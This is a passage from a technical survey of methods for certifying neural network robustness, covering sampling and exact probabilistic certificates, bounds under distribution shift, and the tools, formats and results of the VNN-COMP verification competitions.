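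On an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with rotations of up to 10 degrees, CC-Cert accepted 71.0 percent of 500 images at τ = 10⁻⁴ and 64.6 percent at τ = 10⁻¹⁰. Pautov and colleagues also tested every image on a fixed grid of transformations, and 73.4 percent kept the correct label throughout. But in two tests that combined scaling and brightness changes, CC-Cert accepted slightly more images at τ = 10⁻¹⁰ than passed the grid check. An image that fails at one grid point usually fails at nearby points too, so a failure probability as low as 10⁻¹⁰ is hard to believe for these extra images.

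Webb and colleagues, whose statistical approach appeared in the first section, reach rare failures in stages with a method called multilevel splitting:

1. Draw a set of inputs and keep the tenth with the lowest margins. The highest margin among them becomes the cutoff.
2. Copy these inputs to restore the original number, then move each by small random steps that follow the input distribution but never take the margin above the cutoff.
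3. Repeat until the cutoff reaches zero, and multiply the shares kept at each stage.

Estimating a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ takes about nine stages, because each stage keeps a tenth of the inputs. With 1,000 inputs per stage, this needs thousands of inputs instead of billions, although each must be moved many times in random steps. These steps also require knowing the density of the input distribution, at least up to a constant factor.

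The result has no formal guarantee. If the network has a small failure region far from the inputs with low margins, the first stage may discard every input near that region, and the later stages are then unlikely to find it.

### Enclosing a network between two ReLU networks

Analytical methods avoid sampling error. For a ReLU network whose inputs have a simple density, the failure probability can even be exact. Take the two-neuron network again, with both inputs independent and uniform between −1 and 1. Its margin is linear on each on-off pattern, so the inputs that cause failure form regions with straight sides:

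- If both ReLUs are on, the network fails when x₁ ≥ 0.625. This region has area 39/64.
- If only one is on, the failures form a triangle of area 9/64. There are two such triangles.

The failing inputs have a total area of 57/64 inside a square of area 4, so the failure probability is exactly 57/256, or about 0.223.

Kofnov, Kapla and colleagues (2025), in *Exact Upper and Lower Bounds for the Output Distribution of Neural Networks*, extend this calculation to curved activations:

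1. Compute an interval for every preactivation by interval bound propagation.
2. Divide each activation curve into segments and draw one piecewise linear function above the curve and another below it, using chords and tangents.
3. Write these functions as combinations of ReLUs and assemble them into two ReLU networks, one whose output is never below the original network's and one whose output is never above it. As in linear bound propagation, the sign of each weight determines which function to use.
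4. Divide the input space into pieces on which the ReLU networks are linear.
5. Enclose the input density between simple functions on each piece and integrate them exactly.

The result is a lower and an upper bound on the probability that the output is at most y, for every number y. If the output is the margin, the upper bound at y = 0 is also an upper bound on the failure probability. Using more segments tightens the bounds, and Kofnov and colleagues prove that the bounds converge to the true distribution.

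The activations must be continuous, non-decreasing and piecewise differentiable, as ReLU and tanh are. Some other operations can be built from such functions. For example, the product x₁x₂ equals ½((x₁ + x₂)² − x₁² − x₂²), and squaring is an increasing function of |x|.

The input density must be bounded, piecewise continuous and zero outside some box. It may have several peaks, and the inputs may be correlated. Gaussian noise does not strictly qualify because it can fall outside any box, although Kofnov and colleagues use it in their experiments. As with PROVEN, a user has to allow for the probability that the noise leaves the box.

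The experiments used small networks for flower, wine and diabetes data. In the flower and wine tests, the random inputs represented missing measurements, and their distributions described the possible values. Between one and three inputs were random, and the average gap between the lower and upper bounds ranged from 0.00008 to 0.076. If the gap at y = 0 is 0.01, the upper bound on the failure probability is at least 0.01, so a certificate with τ = 0.001 needs more segments.

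Kofnov and colleagues emphasize that estimates from 100 million random samples often fell outside their bounds. The estimates must usually have missed by a tiny amount, because the standard error with that many samples is at most 0.00005. The misses were mostly where the distribution is flat and the bounds are almost equal.

The number of linear pieces can grow like w^(nL), where w is the width of the widest layer, n is the number of inputs and L is the number of layers. For three layers of 12 neurons, this is about 3 million with two inputs and 2 × 10³² with ten. The paper gives no run times and leaves larger networks to future work.

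### Splitting the input space

*Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2024) presents the input-splitting method that appeared in the BaB-prob tests. Like the probabilistic hulls of the previous section, it divides the input space into boxes, labels them with CROWN, and adds up the probabilities of the safe and unsafe boxes separately.

The method needs only a formula for the probability of any box. Such a formula exists for independent inputs with known distribution functions, for discrete inputs, and for mixtures and networks of such variables. Correlated Gaussian inputs also work after a change of coordinates. For inputs with no upper limit, including heavy-tailed ones, the method splits the range at 0, 1, 2, 4 and so on, until the outermost box has too little probability to matter.

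The random input can describe a population instead of noise. Suppose a network decides on loan applications, and a user wants to prove that the approval rate of a disadvantaged group is at least 0.8 times that of an advantaged group. Boetius and colleagues bound both rates and tighten the bounds until they prove or disprove the claim. If the disadvantaged group's rate is at least 0.45 and the advantaged group's rate is at most 0.55, the ratio is at least 0.818, which proves the claim.

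On aircraft collision-avoidance networks with five inputs, the method took 21 seconds on average, compared with 33 minutes for the earlier tool SpaceScanner. It finished in less than a minute on fairness problems that the tool FairSquare could not solve within 15 minutes.

Boetius and colleagues prove that the method is sound, and that it is complete except in borderline cases, such as when the probability exactly equals the required limit. The proof assumes exact arithmetic.

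The method quickly becomes impractical as the number of inputs grows, because boxes on the border between safe and unsafe inputs always remain undecided. With n inputs and even splitting, halving their total probability takes about 2^(n−1) times as many of these boxes. That factor is 16 for five inputs and more than 500,000 for twenty. Sampling needs only twice as many draws to halve τ, whatever the number of inputs.

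### What generality costs

The table compares the methods that do not need Gaussian noise. For CC-Cert, the random inputs are the parameters of the transformation, not the pixels.

| Method | Needs | Random inputs in tests | Reported time | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anderson and Sojoudi | independent draws | 784 or 3,072 | 0.3 to 2.3 s on MNIST (τ = 0.001) | confidence 1 − δ |
| Pautov and colleagues | independent draws | 1 to 3 | 30 to 2,000 s | only under an assumption that users cannot check |
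| Webb and colleagues | draws and a density | hundreds or more | varies with rarity | none |
| Kofnov and colleagues | a density on a bounded box | 1 to 3 | not reported | certain |
| Boetius and colleagues | the probability of any box | 5 | 21 s on average | certain |

Only the counting and scenario methods give formal guarantees for inputs as large as images. Their certificates can be false, but users can make this very unlikely by choosing a small δ. With δ = 10⁻⁶, the probability that any of 10,000 certificates is false is at most 1 percent.

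None of the five methods protects against attackers, including the two whose bounds hold with certainty. In the MNIST tests, sampling certified an average radius of 0.35 for the network with two layers of 20 neurons, about five times the average distance to the nearest misclassified input.

### Unknown and shifting distributions

A sampling certificate does not require a known input distribution, but the draws must be independent and come from the distribution the network will face. Anderson and Sojoudi warn that draws correlated over time are not independent. For example, a camera recording 25 frames per second captures 13,809 frames in about nine minutes. If neighbouring frames are so similar that only every hundredth one counts as an independent draw, the recording contains 138 draws. With δ = 10⁻⁶, these support a certificate for τ = 0.095, instead of the τ = 0.001 that 13,809 independent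 draws would support.

The second condition fails when the noise changes after testing. If the user can list q possible distributions, Anderson and Sojoudi certify each separately with δ/q in place of δ. With ten distributions, τ = 0.001 and δ = 10⁻⁶, the counting test needs 16,111 draws from each. The certificate also covers every mixture of these distributions, because the failure probability under a mixture is an average of the ten failure probabilities.

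A broader guarantee covers every distribution within some distance of the original. In 2022, Weber and others used the Hellinger distance H, which compares two densities p and q through their overlap:

H² = 1 − ∫ √(p(x)q(x)) dx.

If the failure probability is a under the original distribution, then under any distribution within distance H it is at most

sin²(arcsin √a + arccos(1 − H²)),

as long as the two angles add up to no more than 90 degrees. For a = 0.001 and H = 0.1, the bound is 0.030. This calculation treats the network as a black box, so it works for any architecture.

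The Hellinger distance grows quickly with the number of inputs, even when each input changes little. Suppose an image has 784 pixels with independent Gaussian noise, and the standard deviation rises by 10 percent in every pixel. The overlap falls to 0.17, and the bound on the failure probability rises from 0.001 to 0.98.

Kumar, Levine and others, also in 2022, used the Wasserstein distance between distributions, which measures how far inputs must move on average to turn one distribution into the other. A small Wasserstein distance guarantees little about an ordinary network's accuracy, because a tiny change to an input can change the network's answer. Their certificates therefore rely on randomized smoothing. With Gaussian smoothing noise of standard deviation σ, the vote share of a class changes by at most 0.4/σ per unit of l_2 distance, so the average vote share of the correct class falls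 by at most 0.4/σ times the Wasserstein distance.

In the example with 784 pixels, suppose the standard deviation of the camera noise rises from 0.01 to 0.011. The Wasserstein distance is then about 0.028, and for σ = 0.5 the average vote share falls by at most about 0.022. The Wasserstein bound is far more useful than the Hellinger bound of 0.98. It also covers attackers who change each input by up to 0.028 in l_2, because such changes move the distribution by at most 0.028 in Wasserstein distance.

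The Hellinger distance works better when a few inputs change completely. Suppose 5 percent of the images are replaced by others at an l_2 distance of 10. The Wasserstein distance can be as high as 0.5, which allows the average vote share to fall by 0.4. If the original failure probability is 0.001, the Hellinger bound limits the new one to about 0.065.

In both cases, the user must choose the distance in advance, and the proof does not show that the real shift will stay within it. Sampling from a generator that can produce the shifted inputs avoids this choice, but the certificate then covers only generated inputs.

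## What verification tools and competitions accept

Since 2020, researchers have compared neural network verifiers in an annual competition, VNN-COMP. Its rules, benchmarks and results show which input sets and networks existing tools can handle. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) covers seven tools and 25 benchmarks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) covers the July 2026 competition, with thirteen tools and 30 benchmarks.

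### What a tool receives

Each problem in the competition, called an instance, has four parts:

- a file containing the network
- a condition on the inputs
- a condition on the outputs
- a time limit

Benchmark authors write the two conditions in a language called VNN-LIB. Together the conditions describe a counterexample, so a verifier proves a network safe by showing that no input satisfies both.

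For the two-neuron network from earlier sections, with margin g(x) = 1.25 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂), the input condition could be that x₁ and x₂ lie between −0.5 and 0.5, and the output condition that g ≤ 0. The correct answer is "unsat" (unsatisfiable) because the margin never falls below 0.25 on these inputs. If the inputs could range from −0.7 to 0.7, the correct answer would be "sat", and the tool would have to give a counterexample such as (0.7, 0), where the margin is −0.15. For a classifier with ten classes, the output condition has nine alternatives, one for each other class the network might predict.

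A correct answer earns 10 points, a wrong one loses 150, and no answer within the time limit earns nothing. In 2025, the tool CORA answered eleven of a benchmark's twelve instances correctly and one incorrectly, and ended with −40 points.

### Input sets that the format can express

Until 2025, the competition used VNN-LIB 1.0, which can limit individual inputs and combine those limits with "and" and "or". Ladner and colleagues note that it lacks linear arithmetic constraints. In practice, the input set is a box or a union of boxes. The format can express an l_∞ ball exactly because that ball is a box, but it can't do the same for an l_1 or l_2 ball, where the change allowed in one pixel depends on how much the others have changed.

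Benchmarks get around this in two ways. One is to enclose the real input set in a box. MetaRoom gives each pixel the range of values it takes as a camera moves by about a hundredth of a millimetre or turns by a fraction of a thousandth of a degree. safeNLP turns rewordings of a sentence into lists of 30 numbers and uses the smallest box that contains them. These boxes also include inputs that no camera movement or rewording produces. The other way is to build the change into the network, as Mohapatra and colleagues did for colour shifts. Dist Shift joins an image generator to a digit classifier, and its input condition limits the generator's latent values.

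VNN-LIB 2.0, released in 2026, has a formal grammar. It allows nonlinear arithmetic, so a user should be able to describe an l_2 ball directly by requiring the squared changes to the input to add up to at most ε². A query can also involve several networks or compare two runs of the same network, for example to prove that raising an input never lowers the output.

Tools rarely needed these features in 2026. All 24 regular benchmarks came in both versions, so version 1.0 was enough for them. Only four of the six extended-track benchmarks required version 2.0, and those four contained 200 of the competition's 3,618 instances. The organizers want to use only version 2.0 from next year.

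Standard queries in both versions cannot include a probability distribution. A user can ask whether any image in a set fails, but not whether more than one noisy image in 1,000 does. When Wang and Tsiotras tested BaB-prob on networks from VNN-COMP, they had to supply the Gaussian noise and the permitted failure probability themselves.

### Activations and completeness

The table lists the tools in 2026 ranking order. The last two columns are based on the developers' descriptions or, if the developers name no activations, on the benchmarks that the tool entered.

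| Tool | Place 2025 | Place 2026 | Networks accepted | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | 1 | ReLU, sigmoid, tanh, trigonometric functions, transformers | proven for ReLU |
| Vibecheck | – | 2 | entered all benchmarks | no claim |
| PyRAT | 3 | 3 | ReLU, sigmoid, softmax, floor | claimed for ReLU only |
| NeuralSAT | 2 | 4 | entered all regular benchmarks | no claim |
| NNV | 5 | 5 | feed-forward, convolutional, recurrent | exact analysis "when possible" |
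| CORA | 4 | 6 | entered ReLU and sigmoid benchmarks | no claim |
| Bright | – | 7 | ReLU only | no claim |
| n2v | – | 8 | entered all benchmarks | exact analysis for some networks |
| SuperSimple | – | 9 | entered all benchmarks | incomplete by design |
| ACT | – | 10 | entered ReLU, sigmoid and softmax benchmarks | no claim |
| nnenum | 6 | 11 | ReLU | claimed for ReLU |
| SobolBox | 7 | 12 | any, as a black box | none, and its proofs are unsound |
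| Agate | – | 13 | most common operations | claimed, by splitting the inputs |

PyRAT's developers claim completeness only for ReLU networks, even though the tool accepts sigmoid and softmax, which splitting cannot make linear.

A tool's rank depends on both how many benchmarks it can run and how well it does on each. Each benchmark is worth up to 100 points, and a tool that cannot run a benchmark gets no points for it. In 2025, nnenum entered only 11 of the 16 regular benchmarks and came sixth, although it solved all 186 instances of ACAS Xu, the aircraft collision-avoidance benchmark. Katz and colleagues had needed hours or days for some of these properties, while the 2025 time limit was 116 seconds.

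Writing a broad verifier also seems to have become easier. Vibecheck's developers built it in two months with an AI coding assistant, mostly using Claude Opus 4.8. SuperSimple runs an attack, then CROWN and α-CROWN without splitting, and still finished ahead of four other tools.

### How many benchmarks go beyond straight pieces

In the overview by Kaulen and colleagues, four of the 16 regular benchmarks and four of the nine extended ones include something other than linear layers and activations made of straight pieces:

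- **Regular:** cGAN and LinearizeNN (vision transformers), NN4Sys and Dist Shift (sigmoid)
- **Extended:** ml4acopf (sigmoid and trigonometric functions), ViT (softmax), Collins Aerospace (squares), YOLO (sigmoid)

This count excludes a traffic-sign benchmark because its activation function, which jumps from −1 to 1, is still linear on each side of the jump.

Two of the eight entries, LinearizeNN and YOLO, are doubtful. The ReLU verifier nnenum solved all 60 instances of LinearizeNN, which would be surprising if these networks contained transformers. The overview lists 1 to 308 inputs for YOLO, although its images have 8,112 values. It lists the same range for NN4Sys, so the sigmoid in the YOLO entry may be a copying error too. The true count is therefore between six and eight of the 25 benchmarks.

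A benchmark enters the regular track if at least half of the tool teams vote for it. In 2026, ml4acopf, ViT and YOLO moved from the extended track to the regular track, which left Collins Aerospace as the only one of these eight benchmarks in the extended track. More teams may now be able to handle such networks, but four extended benchmarks without curved activations also moved up, so the teams may just have voted for more benchmarks.

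### Results on ReLU and other networks

The table gives the percentage of instances that three leading tools solved in 2025, either by a proof or by a counterexample.

| Benchmark | Activations | Inputs | Instances | α,β-CROWN | NeuralSAT | PyRAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | ReLU | 5 | 186 | 100 | 100 | 99.5 |
| safeNLP | ReLU | 30 | 1,080 | 100 | 99.1 | 90.6 |
| CORA | ReLU | 784 or 3,072 | 180 | 85.0 | 84.4 | 82.2 |
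| CIFAR-100 | ReLU | 3,072 | 200 | 64.5 | 56.0 | 43.0 |
| cGAN | some transformers | 5 | 21 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Dist Shift | ReLU and sigmoid | 792 | 72 | 100 | 100 | 98.6 |
| NN4Sys | ReLU and sigmoid | 1 to 308 | 194 | 100 | 61.9 | 20.6 |

α,β-CROWN solved every instance of the benchmarks with curved activations, yet it left more than a third of the CIFAR-100 instances open. This does not make curved networks easier to verify. The cGAN benchmark has five inputs, and 784 of the 792 inputs in Dist Shift appear to be the pixels of a fixed image, which leaves eight that can vary. The CIFAR-100 networks have millions of parameters and thousands of varying inputs, and the benchmark's authors had removed the images that plain CROWN could certify.

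NN4Sys separates the tools most clearly. Its authors include the α,β-CROWN team, which may account for part of that tool's lead.

Large networks remain hard to verify even when they are trained for certification. For a 2026 benchmark, Konstantin Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 instances from six convolutional networks, allowing up to 1,000 seconds per instance, and 2,994 remained undecided. The undecided share was highest, at 14.3 percent, for a wide CIFAR-10 network at an l_∞ radius of 2/255.

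The number of solved instances can also include false proofs. On CIFAR-100 in 2025, NNV answered "unsat" (no counterexample exists) for 190 of the 200 instances and took first place. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 29 instances, so at least 19 of NNV's answers conflict with them. NNV includes a method for large networks that gives only probabilistic guarantees, and the competition has no separate answer for "probably safe", so this method may have produced the conflicting answers.

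SobolBox bases its results on samples. It returned "unsat", meaning no counterexample exists, for 795 safeNLP instances, but α,β-CROWN proved only 433 safe and found counterexamples for all the others. At least 362 of SobolBox's results therefore conflict with a counterexample, but the main scoring penalized only 21. A second scoring allowed counterexamples a rounding error of 10⁻⁶, which raised the number of incorrect results across the regular track from 55 to 437 for SobolBox and from zero to 19 for NNV.

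The 2026 rules treat rounding more carefully. A counterexample must meet the input condition exactly. If its output misses the required limit by no more than 10⁻⁴, the tool that produced it still gets its points, but the counterexample cannot refute another tool's proof.

### Reshaping problems to fit

Some benchmarks look more like real applications than they are, because their authors had to change the problem before any tool could read it.

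In the ml4acopf benchmark, a ReLU network predicts settings for an electric power grid. A verifier must prove that these settings violate the grid's physical constraints by no more than a given tolerance. The constraints include sines and cosines, which VNN-LIB 1.0 could not express, so the benchmark adds layers to the network that compute each violation. The output condition is then a simple threshold. A tool that supports only ReLU networks could handle the original predictor but not the added layers.

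LinearizeNN has a similar problem with a simpler solution. Its property compares the output of an aircraft controller with a linear function of the input, but version 1.0 could not relate outputs to inputs. LinearizeNN therefore passes the inputs through to the last layer and computes the comparison there.

The aim of LSNC-ReLU is to prove that a neural network keeps a drone stable, which requires a model of how the drone moves. The α,β-CROWN team trained a small ReLU network to imitate the equations of motion of a two-dimensional drone, so the problem contains no trigonometric functions. As when ReLUs replace a sigmoid, a proof that relies on the imitation does not by itself hold for the original equations.

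The ViT benchmark uses small transformers that keep the softmax. Its two image classifiers have two or three layers and between 68,000 and 76,000 parameters, and they use batch normalization instead of layer normalization. They classify about 60 and 62 percent of CIFAR-10 images correctly, and the tools must certify an l_∞ radius of 1/255. The competition's largest ReLU image classifier, VGG-16, has 138 million parameters, though some of its instances change only a single pixel.

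### New methods that keep the old assumptions

Two papers from July 2026 add new capabilities to verification while keeping both ReLU and a norm ball. Boyer, Rambour and colleagues (2026), in *Fast SDP certification of neural networks*, reduce the cost of semidefinite programming for classifiers with many classes. Earlier methods of this type solve a separate program for each rival class, which means 999 programs for one image with 1,000 possible labels. Boyer and colleagues give each rival j a weight βⱼ that is either 0 or 1, require the weights to add up to 1, and minimize

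f_c(x) − Σ βⱼfⱼ(x),

where c is the correct class. The minimum puts the whole weight on the most dangerous rival, so a single program covers all of them. The semidefinite relaxation of this program gives a lower bound, and the image is certified if the bound is nonnegative.

These weights would work with any activation, but the rest of the formulation depends on ReLU. The output y = ReLU(z) is the only number that satisfies

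y ≥ 0, y ≥ z and y(y − z) = 0.

The last equation forces y to be 0 or z, and the inequalities make it the larger of the two. Polynomial equations and inequalities cannot describe a sigmoid exactly. The l_∞ ball also suits the method, because it restricts each input x to a range from l to u, which can be written as the quadratic inequality (u − x)(x − l) ≥ 0.

*Privacy-Preserving Robustness Verification for Neural Networks* (Song, Luan and colleagues, 2026) presents SecureCROWN, a protocol for verifying a network when both the data and the weights must stay private. For example, a hospital may be unable to share its scans, while the company that owns the network wants to keep its weights secret. SecureCROWN splits every private number into two random-looking shares, one for each party. The parties use these shares to compute linear bounds, and the data owner learns only the final lower bound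 on the margin. This takes 0.1 to 200 seconds, depending on the network and the connection.

The protocol assumes that both parties follow the rules, and it covers fully connected ReLU networks and l_∞ balls. Ordinary CROWN first checks whether each ReLU is always on, always off or undecided, which is expensive when the bounds l and u are secret. Song and colleagues replace such checks with arithmetic that is the same in every case. ReLU makes this fairly easy. For example, the slope of its upper line is always

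(ReLU(u) − ReLU(l))/(u − l),

which gives 1, 0 or u/(u − l) as required. For a sigmoid, CROWN may also have to search for a tangent point at each neuron, and doing that on secret shares would probably cost much more.
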